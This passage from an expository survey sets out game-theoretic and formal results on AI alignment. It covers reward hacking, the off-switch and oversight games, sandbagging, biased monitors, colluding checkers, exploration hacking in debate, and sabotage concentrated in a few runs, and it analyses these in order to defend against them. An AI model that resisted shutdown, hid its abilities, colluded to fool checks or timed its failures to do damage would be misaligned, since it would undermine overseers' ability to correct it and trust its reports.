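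Skalse and colleagues proved that when all random policies are available, raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's value is found by multiplying the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy takes that action there, then adding the results. The proxy and true values are therefore both linear in these frequencies. Unless they rise and fall together or one is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to optimal or almost free of randomness.

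For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified and excluded. That paper also extends the impossibility result to systems that have the right reward but plan with an imperfect model of how the world responds. For these systems, even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a safe approximation, but the paper derives how far ahead they can plan while keeping any misrankings small.

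These theorems show that a bad change exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy undervalues only policies that training would never come across. For example, a reward for washing dishes could count as hackable because it undervalues solving climate change, which a robot is very unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes.

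*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition of reward hacking. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, such as doctors' ordinary prescribing, and optimising it must leave people worse off than that policy did. If patients' satisfaction usually goes with better health, but a program trained on satisfaction leaves them less healthy than their doctors did, the program has hacked the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that correcting the proxy with further feedback can rule out hacking.

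Experiments confirm that imperfect rewards are sometimes hacked. In 2022 work cited by Skalse and colleagues, Alexander Pan and others designed imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five. In some experiments the true reward rose at first and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so early success is weak evidence of safety. A more recent case is the model that learned to impersonate its judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

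Munos and colleagues suggest that Nash learning might avoid reward hacking because it uses a preference model instead of a score. But a preference model is also fitted to limited data, so training can exploit its errors too. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting how hard training optimises a learned reward and testing the resulting policy before using it. Another approach is to build a system that remains uncertain about what people want.

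### What developers use

In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues described RLHF as the main method that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to make language models more capable and controllable. In June 2026 Halpern and colleagues still treated Bradley–Terry fitting, followed by training with a penalty for drift, as the standard process, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also calls the Bradley–Terry reward model standard. These descriptions come from researchers, not from the companies' own accounts of how they trained their 2026 models.

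Halpern and colleagues also report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the scores. This ranks answers by Copeland score instead of Borda score. B would then get no extra credit for beating its misspelled copy unanimously rather than narrowly, but a 51–49 split would also count as much as complete agreement.

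## When will a capable system defer to people or come to agree with them?

A slightly wrong goal does less harm if people can stop the system that pursues it. But a system that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would leave the switch alone. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what a person values, but it doesn't know how much she would value the action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

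Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always chooses correctly, she allows the action only when it is worth +10, so waiting is worth 6. If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. Either way, the robot does best to wait. This can change when the robot is more confident:

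| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

At 99% confidence, the robot does better to act alone than to wait for the person who errs, because waiting for her is best only when its confidence is between 1/3 and 8/9. At 99%, it should wait only for someone who errs less than about 2% of the time.

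Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, however confident the robot is. The robot learns from her decision whether the action is good, and free information can't make a choice worse on average. But the robot has to treat her decision as evidence. If it regards a switch-off as a random event, then waiting amounts to choosing at random between acting and being off, which on average can't beat the better of the two.

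The robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain. Suppose its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean 1. Waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide then adds 0.08 to the expected value if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.40 if it is 2. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified were less useful, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

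The off-switch game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the same four researchers introduced in 2016. A person and a robot act over many steps and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the robot infers it from her behaviour. These games, also called assistance games, are hard to solve. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, cite a 2014 proof by Alan Fern and others that choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete in a closely related model. They describe a 2025 system by Cassidy Laidlaw and others as the first scalable approach. It assists players of the building game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

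### When a robot has reason not to wait

A robot should sometimes act without deferring to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot may act when it should defer. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and not acting 0, and the person misjudges the action 20% of the time. A robot that estimates a 99% chance that the action is good calculates an expected value of 9.7 for acting and 7.9 for waiting for the person's decision, so it acts. If the true chance is 60%, acting yields −2 on average, while waiting would have yielded 3.2.

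*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, so developers shouldn't use learning methods that ignore uncertainty. But an uncertain robot can still act alone, as the one in the example does at 95% confidence. A robot also tends to become more confident as it learns about people. This is harmless if its beliefs are accurate, but the game doesn't ensure that they are.

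The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about her goals in this game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. The game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In the version from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance determines the action's value and only the person learns it. Overman and Bayati report that Andrew Garber and others proved in 2025 that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the person's goals. For example, a robot that has seen a lab result might expect a doctor who hasn't seen it to stop a good treatment.

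The most important assumption in the off-switch game is that the robot's goal is whatever the person values. A robot that is uncertain about some other goal has no reason to treat the person's decision as evidence about that goal. The game therefore explains why an aligned but uncertain system would defer, but not how to build one.

### Deciding when to ask

Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch game to long tasks, without requiring the system to be uncertain about people's goals. They start with a finished AI system that proposes an action at each step. An added control layer chooses whether to carry out the proposal ("play") or "ask". At the same time, the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the layer asks and she oversees, she can change the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

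The main theorem requires the interaction to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, when either player alone changes strategy, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as a shared function called the potential. The theorem also assumes that the person gains nothing from being asked more often, apart from any effect on the potential. Suppose the system switches from asking to acting on its own in one situation and gains 3 points. The potential then rises by 3, so the person gains at least 3. Under these conditions, the system can't benefit from this extra autonomy at the person's expense.

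Giving the two players the same reward is the easiest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the theorem obvious, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. Their experiments use a shared reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee weakens quickly if the players' rewards differ by small private amounts of up to κ per step. The person can then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the previous step's, or 400κ when γ = 0.99.

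For the shared reward, they prove that if some pair of strategies avoids every unsafe action, then the safe pair with the least oversight is an equilibrium among safe strategies. However, the players can also settle on an unsafe equilibrium. The table shows their shared reward for one dangerous step, using the costs from the first experiment:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| System plays | −50 | −50.1 |
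| System asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the person never oversees, the system only loses by asking, and if the system never asks, the person only loses by overseeing. "Play and trust" is therefore stable, although it leads to the unsafe action. A little oversight is enough to disrupt it, since asking becomes the better choice once the person oversees more than one time in 500. Independent learning provably converges in these games, but the theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium it will reach.

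Both experiments reached the good outcome. In the first, a program learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then added lava to the grid. When the program asked and the simulated person oversaw, she replaced its move with a random safe one. The share of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, while the program's rate of asking and the person's rate of overseeing each fell from about 50% to 28%.

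The second experiment used 144 tasks in which an assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock, and vague instructions create risks. Two language models with 30 billion parameters learned the roles of the system and its human overseer. On test tasks, the system asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but both were trained on the same reward, and oversight always prevented the harm, whereas a tired human overseer would miss some of it.

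### How many messages agreement takes

A person and a system that disagree could also talk until they agree. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people with a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence, can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on, their opinions must be the same.

Suppose a patient has one of nine equally likely conditions, numbered 1 to 9, and a drug is harmful for conditions 3 and 4. A doctor's test shows whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. A system's test shows whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or exactly 9. The true condition is 1. The doctor and the system share their estimates of the chance of harm, which are 1/3 for the doctor and 1/2 for the system. The doctor then repeats 1/3, which lets the system rule out condition 4. If her test had shown 4–6, she would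 have inferred from the system's estimate that the condition was 4, and she would have said that harm was certain. The system therefore changes its estimate to 1/3.

Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that two parties with a common prior can agree to within ε with probability 1 − δ after exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. This bound doesn't depend on how many possibilities there are. For agreement within 10 percentage points in 95% of cases, it is about 2,000 messages, leaving out a constant factor.

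People and programs can't do the calculations that perfect rationality requires. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, 2025) instead requires predictions to stay calibrated given what the other party has just said. For example, if the system often answers 70% after the doctor says 50%, the event must happen in 70% of those cases.

To see why this leads to agreement, suppose the parties still differ by at least 0.1 in 5% of conversations. When a calibrated reply differs from the previous prediction by at least 0.1, its average squared error is lower by at least 0.1² = 0.01. Each round therefore reduces the average across all conversations by at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. That average starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so the parties can disagree this much for at most 2,000 rounds. Aaronson's theorem gives the same number,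 but it requires a common prior and this argument doesn't. Developers can build calibration into a system, but they can't ensure that the person is calibrated.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and two parties each see a different one and estimate the chance that the results differ. Both say 1/2 and agree at once, although together they know the answer. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, rule out cases like this by requiring that each party's information be less useful to someone who already has the other's. But the published bounds are very weak. With two possible actions, they need about 10¹⁴ rounds to guarantee, in 95% of cases, estimates within 0.1 of what the parties would conclude by pooling their information.

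Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree about M objectives without a common prior. The agents first exchange messages until they can construct a common prior, and then use a known agreement protocol. If each task has at most D possible situations, the number of messages is at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

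For one objective and two agents, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is on the order of 40,000, and doubling the number of agents multiplies it by 128. But with sixty yes-or-no facts about a patient, D is about 10¹⁸.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out a faster protocol. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that even perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can't avoid the communication overhead when the number of objectives or agents grows exponentially. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages can still reach agreement, but the time they need grows exponentially with the number of situations, agents and tasks.

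Nayebi recommends avoiding huge task spaces or using coordination methods that scale better. In the AAAI 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi advises agreeing on a few priorities instead of trying to encode all human values, and concentrating oversight on safety-critical situations. Known structure in a task can also reduce how much the parties must agree on. If a doctor and a system already know that the right dose is a linear function of two scores, they only have to agree on three numbers, however many possible patients there are.

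### Letting imperfect systems compete

The agreement protocols assume that everyone reports what they believe. Collina and colleagues instead study AI providers who design their systems' answers to steer the user towards the providers' own aims. For example, a doctor might consult systems from several drug companies, which care about patients' health but also want to sell their own drugs.

The condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims, plus a constant, matches the user's aim to within ε for every action and situation. If each of two companies gains only the sales the other loses, the average of their aims is exactly the patients' health. The condition can hold even if both systems are badly misaligned.

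In every Nash equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system. Suppose patients' health averages 0.6 in equilibrium but would average 0.8 with an aligned system. If either company switched to answering as an aligned system would, health would rise to 0.8. The average of the two companies' payoffs would also rise from 0.6 to 0.8, so at least one company would gain by switching, and the original situation was not an equilibrium.

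The proof works only if the result is the same whichever company switches. This condition holds if an aligned system could lead the doctor to the best action, or if she evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one.

Advice from several biased systems can still lead to wrong decisions if the systems don't take one another into account. Suppose a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and acquits if the chances are even. The prosecutor wants convictions, the defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. A prosecutor who ignores the defence says nothing, because the judge would convict without any advice. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. The judge then acquits half of the guilty and gets 5/3 points on average instead of 2.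 A prosecutor who took the defence into account would identify the guilty defendants, which would double the prosecution's payoff.

Random errors in training might produce a suitable mix of aims. If the systems' errors are independent and average to zero, a large enough group of systems will almost certainly meet the condition. But with 10 actions, 1,000 situations and ε = 0.05, the published formula requires about 2,580 systems for 95% confidence. Only a few companies make leading models, and models often share errors.

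Collina and colleagues tested the condition on moral judgements and film ratings, with 100 variants of one prompt standing in for differently misaligned systems. The best weighted combination had a squared error 52% lower than the best single variant's on the moral judgements and 75% lower on the film ratings. A plain average did worse than the best single variant on the film ratings. These errors are averages, whereas ε in the theorem is a maximum. The film ratings came from people, but a language model supplied the "human" moral judgements. In a third test, combinations of nine language models matched individual people's survey answers better than any one model did.

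They also simulated small markets with up to six providers. The user's result never fell below the theoretical bound, and a second provider usually helped significantly. But the theorem assumes that providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute, and that the user draws the right conclusions from their answers. It also covers only one user, or many who share an aim. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) sets out similar conditions for users whose aims differ.

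### Designing the incentives

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that a developer can set a system's rewards and permissions but doesn't know the system's preferences or all of its abilities. The theory relies on the fact that a system can hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, but can't fake one it lacks.

Suppose a system makes purchases, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. Only the system knows the right amount, and it always tries to overspend by a fixed sum. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best spending limit is £1,000 minus that sum. Say a weak system can spend at most £800 and tries to overspend by £100, while a strong one can spend any amount and tries to overspend by £400. A developer who could tell them apart would limit the weak one to £800 and the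 strong one to £600. But if the limits depend on a test, the strong system will underperform to get the higher limit. If both types are equally likely, the developer's best option is to ignore the test and set a limit of about £710 for both.

Suppose instead that the strong system wants to overspend by only £100 and the weak one by £400. The best limits are then £900 for the strong system and £600 for the weak one. The strong system gains by showing its ability, so the test works as well as if the developer already knew which system it had. Whether a system has a reason to sandbag therefore depends on whether more capable systems are also more biased. Leading AI companies require stricter safeguards for more capable models, which could also give a model a reason to underperform.

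A weaker monitor can supervise a strong system, but it may be biased too. Suppose the monitor is biased towards overspending by £100, and the strong system is either unbiased or biased towards overspending by £300. The monitor can tell which kind of system it has, but can't work out the right amount to spend. If it can only approve or reject the system, it approves both kinds. If it can set the system's rewards, spending is always £100 too high. When the chance that the strong system is biased is below about 9%, it is best for people if the monitor can only approve or reject. Above 12%, it is best if the monitor sets rewards, and in between, it is best if the monitor sets spending limits.

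Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards that leads even a biased monitor to make the strong system spend exactly the right amount. If the monitor misstates the strong system's bias, the rewards lead that system to spend an extreme amount, which the monitor also dislikes. This deters lying, but honest mistakes cause extreme spending too, 1% of the time if the monitor misjudges the bias by £10.

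Two systems can also check each other when nobody knows the truth. Suppose they inspect a program that is faulty half the time. If it is sound, both get a clean result. If it is faulty, one of them, chosen at random, finds the fault. People want to approve only sound programs, but both systems prefer to approve everything. A system with a clean result should expect the other to have one too with probability 2/3, while a system that finds the fault knows that the other didn't. Peer scoring rewards each system according to how well its report predicts the other's:

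| Report | Score if the other reports "clean" | Score if the other reports "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other system is honest, a system that finds no fault scores 5/9 on average by reporting that result and 1/3 by lying. A system that finds a fault scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by lying. Large enough rewards can therefore make honesty the better choice, whatever the systems prefer, provided that different private information always leads to different beliefs about the other system and that the developer knows those beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tianyi Qiu and others, in which training with peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when it was trained to deceive.

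### If the systems collude

If both systems always report "clean", each scores 7/9, more than the 2/3 that honesty earns on average, and people approve every faulty program. Either system could then score 1 by reporting a fault, so collusion requires some way to stop them from doing that. Copies of the same model might collude just because they make the same choice. A bad equilibrium can also arise without collusion. If one system always reports "fault" and the other always reports "clean", neither gains by changing, and people never approve anything. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that honesty is one equilibrium, and leave deterring collusion to future work.

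Competition between providers is harder to undermine. If the user's aim is exactly a weighted average of the providers' aims, and every weight is positive, any deal that benefits all the providers also benefits the user. Side payments can change this. Suppose the user's aim is one quarter the first provider's and three quarters the second's. Compared with aligned answers, some biased answers give the first provider 0.5 more and the second 0.3 less, so the user loses 0.1. Without a deal, the second provider would switch to aligned answers. If the first provider pays it 0.4 not to switch, both providers gain 0.1 and the user still loses 0.1. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what each provider can gain by acting alone.

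## What do these theorems promise for a model in use?

A theorem that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show that any particular system is safe. Someone also has to argue that training reached that equilibrium, that the system stays there once people use it, and that its remaining mistakes do little harm. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which they hold. For the dosing program, the objective might be at most one overdose in ten million patients, and the scope might exclude children.

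### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for an imagined system that does AI research inside an AI company. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

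The sketch has four main claims, and each depends on several others:

| Main claim | What has to be true | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training taught the debaters to play well | Good play is possible with realistic computing power | Proof |
| | Training has settled down | Observation that rewards have stopped rising |
| | Training is able to find good play | Weak theory, from much simpler games |
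| | The debaters didn't hold back during training | Hope, since no method exists yet |
| 2. Good play means correct answers | Debate gives the verdict that examining every argument would give | Proof |
| | Examining every argument would find the truth | Informal theoretical argument |
| | People, and the models that imitate them, judge well | Experiments |
| | Small errors don't change the verdict | Hope (evidence left blank) |
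| 3. The system stays honest in use | Training continues during use | Checks on the set-up |
| 4. The remaining errors can't do unacceptable harm | Sabotage takes more bad actions than the system can get away with | Experts' threat modelling and a calculation |

Proofs support only two of the ten rows. Prover-estimator debate was unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch. Its theorem now supports those two rows if its assumptions hold, and the later protocol in which honest play is a dominant strategy supports them more strongly. Neither result shows that debaters explore properly in training or that real arguments are stable.

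The fourth row concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it would prefer people not to learn. Training would then settle on play that looks like an equilibrium but isn't one. One proposed test freezes one debater and keeps training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues also suggest using explanations of the network's internals, as the Alignment Research Center hopes to do for rare failures. They consider the missing exploration guarantee a major gap, but say their view that exploration hacking is the main risk at this step is "mostly a hunch".

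Buhl and colleagues call this type of argument an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that if the system performs well enough in training, it is approximately aligned. The guarantee has three main conditions: the debaters must explore fully, a dishonest debater must not be able to win with obfuscated arguments, and human judgements must reward correct answers reliably enough. The known protocols that resist obfuscation need stability. If a query is unstable, prover-estimator debate returns no answer, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

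According to the sketch, current techniques don't make the argument strong. The sketch is useful because it shows which missing result would help most. A better theorem about debate would strengthen two rows that already have proofs, while a reliable test for exploration hacking would fill an empty one.

### Training that never stops

A model that behaved well in training may behave differently in use, either because the tasks are different or because it was only pretending. In the sketch, the company therefore keeps training the model during use. Debates evaluate every action the system takes, and the company retrains the model after every k steps with the same rewards as before. A separate process debates each finished paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of missing a false paper, the chance that five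 debates all miss it is 1 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't hold if the judges share a blind spot, because all five debates may then miss the paper for the same reason.

Retraining works only where no single mistake is a disaster. If one bad decision causes a loss of at most ρ and the training signal is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most on the order of ρk√T. If the training signal misses a fraction ε′ of errors, the total loss can increase by up to ρε′T. The average loss per decision is then at most about ρk/√T + ρε′.

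Suppose ρ is £100, the model is retrained after every 100 decisions, and ε′ is one in 10,000. Leaving out constants, the first term is about £10 per decision after a million decisions and 10p after 10 billion. The second term stays at 1p, however much further training the model gets.

Several other conditions must hold for as long as the system is in use. The company must follow the procedure, and outsiders could verify that it does. The resets must work, and copies of the system must not coordinate across them. Continued training must not make the system capable enough to do harm with fewer bad actions. Buhl and colleagues also worry about papers that contain no false statement but mislead slightly, many times over.

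### The remaining ε

A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million has a thousand failures a day. To have a 99% chance of a day with no failures, it would have to fail on only about one request in 100 billion. Testing can't establish a rate that low, because 95% confidence would require 300 billion trials without a failure.

A thousand failures may be tolerable if they occur at random and most are trivial. Learning theory usually treats failures as a random sample of ordinary use. But a system with aims of its own could have the same average error rate as one that fails at random, while behaving perfectly on 999,999 requests and failing on the one where failure would do the most damage.

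Suppose the research system takes 10,000 actions per run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotaging a run requires at least 30 bad actions. An average run then has ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about one in four million. But the system could have the same average error rate and sabotage a third of its runs, by taking 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others.

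Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and ask how many errors a run can contain. This is the right question, but answering it requires a limit on the errors in each run, and prover-estimator debate limits only their average over many runs. The newer protocol does better here, but it still relies on the human answers at the bottom of the argument.

If a single error could be catastrophic, retraining the system afterward is too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the system takes any of them. They also hope that people rarely misjudge the worst actions, which would leave mostly minor errors. They are "far from confident" in these techniques.

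### Does Rice's theorem rule out verification?

Some researchers argue that no method could ever verify alignment, often starting from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never recommends an overdose". No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

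Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever recommends an overdose. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program that runs M on w, discarding M's output, and then recommends an overdose. The new program recommends an overdose exactly when M stops on w. The tool could therefore tell whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the tool cannot exist.

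*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that alignment can't be verified. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They therefore recommend that developers build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to add it to an arbitrary model afterwards.

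Rice's theorem rules out a general method that works for all programs, including those that run forever. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that it may still be possible to settle particular cases. The dosing program is one network that always stops, and it has 2⁶⁰ possible inputs. Running it on every input would give the right answer, but would take thousands of years. In principle, the same kind of check would work for a language model with a fixed limit on the length of its prompts and replies. The obstacle is the time required, so the relevant theorems are the hardness results for networks. An agent that keeps its own notes and works without a time limit is closer to Rice's setting. Melo and colleagues want every AI system to be guaranteed to stop after finitely many steps.

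Nor does the theorem apply to a program that somebody wrote to be easy to check. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates Rice's theorem with the function that adds one to a number. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it computes this function. Yet anyone can write a program that returns n + 1 and see that it is correct. Similarly, a hospital can add a final step that replaces any dose above the legal limit with the limit. It is then easy to prove that the program never exceeds the limit, even if nobody understands the network inside. (This doesn't prove that the dose is right for the patient.)

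*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes another impossibility argument, based on information instead of running time. It argues that a fixed verifier has a limited descriptive capacity, and that some cases contain more information than it can handle, however long it runs. But if a claim concerns finitely many inputs and the program always stops, a full record of checking every input proves the claim when it is true. That record may be far too long to write down, so the obstacle is again the resources required.

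### What worst-case hardness implies

A hardness result can hold even if most instances are easy. For example, deciding whether guards can be split into two equally strong groups is NP-complete. But with 100 guards whose strengths are whole numbers up to 1,000, a computer can solve the problem in about 5 million steps by listing every total that some group reaches, up to half the overall strength. If the strengths have 100 digits, nearly every group can have a different total, and the list could have more than 10²⁹ entries.

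The result doesn't imply that typical instances are easy, either. Cryptographers need problems whose randomly chosen instances are hard, such as factoring the product of two large random primes. Assuming that such problems exist is stronger than assuming that P differs from NP, and nobody knows how to derive the first assumption from the second. Worst-case theorems therefore don't settle whether an ordinarily trained network is hard to check.

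A hospital can also insist on proof despite these hardness results. If checking for overdoses is intractable in general, any fast checker that is never wrong must sometimes answer "can't tell". The hospital can refuse to buy any program that gets this answer, though it will then turn away some safe ones. This policy is workable for small networks, but it would currently exclude nearly all large language models of interest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

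### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

The strongest case for proof is in *Provably safe systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". The paper argues that a powerful AI system can find a proof about a large language model that people couldn't follow, and a checker of a few hundred lines of code can verify it. People then need to understand only the checker and the specification, which states what the proof establishes. Nobody can yet specify "don't harm humans", but the paper argues that proving properties that are easy to specify would already bring large gains.

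*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a safety specification, a model of how the world responds to the system, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. If a full proof is out of reach, the verifier could instead prove a limit on the probability of failure, or prove that the system will approach the specification with enough data or computing power. All of these guarantees depend on the world model, so a proof that a dose is safe for a simulated patient may not hold for a real patient if the simulation is inaccurate.

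*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects earlier objections to claims of certainty. Proofs can contain mistakes, and a proof about an algorithm doesn't cover the physical machine that runs it. These are good reasons not to claim 100% safety, but they apply equally to proofs about bridges and encryption, which are still useful.

RESI wants to specify safety properties and then invent mechanisms that have them, so that people can analyse the guarantees before deployment. It also plans to study whether guarantees survive when people combine systems, since they often don't. For example, if two clinics each use a program that never prescribes more than 100 mg, a patient who visits both may take 200 mg. RESI treats an impossibility result as a sign that researchers should reformulate the problem. It answers the question of whether this approach is fast enough by saying that definitions and partial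 results can improve current systems along the way.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers a specific design, the Scientist AI Predictor, which only estimates how likely statements are to be true. If a newspaper wrote that a drug is safe, the training data record as a fact only that the newspaper wrote it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the drug is safe. This should lead it to learn what is true instead of imitating what people say, including what they say about their own goals.

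The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting beliefs and the training data. The Predictor is disinterested in the sense that training must never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. It may forecast the effects of its answers, but training does not reward it for causing them.

Bengio and colleagues express this condition as a symmetry. Suppose a number goes up or down by one at each step, published forecasts influence which way it goes, and the starting beliefs treat up and down alike. A Predictor with this symmetry that pushes the number up at 3 must push it down equally hard at −3. It therefore can't steer the number towards 5 from everywhere, since that would mean pushing up at both points. It could still steer the number towards zero, because that target is symmetric. How much protection the condition gives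 depends on which symmetries the real situation has.

A guardrail surrounds the Predictor. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much the release would raise the odds of some harm that the designers have named. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, despite this guardrail, using it would raise the overall odds of the harm by more than a second limit, as judged by the true posterior. Their main theorem is

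chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R and C are defined by grouping all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. After training, the dangerous share is therefore at most C × R in every group, and so at most C × R overall. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

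The theorems' practical value therefore depends on the argument that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either in practice. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. A search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and great harm occurs only if it approves 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors in a group make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, only a 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ share make all 10,000. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

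Independence is a poor assumption here, because the same weights produce all 10,000 answers. The answers can all be wrong together without any coordination. If a Predictor gave every question the same probability, it would never predict that a reply would increase the harm, so the guardrail would approve everything the chatbot wrote. Training should quickly eliminate such crude Predictors, but R is the worst share in any group, including groups with a high loss. A version of the bound in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by treating each group separately, but it still needs an argument that the well-trained groups contain few dangerous members.

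Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each answer raises the odds of harm by 1%, a thousand answers could multiply them by about 21,000, taking the risk from one in a million to about 2%. The designers have to show separately that the guardrail's limit for each answer keeps the total risk acceptable.

By its own account, the paper establishes a mathematical framework, a formal definition of indifference to consequences, and the bound. It lists much that it doesn't establish. The guarantee doesn't cover:

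- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- hazards that the posterior itself fails to recognise
- starting beliefs or data that somebody has rigged
- people who misuse honest predictions, or who craft inputs to trick the system
- agents that use the Predictor to decide what to do
- several Predictors interacting

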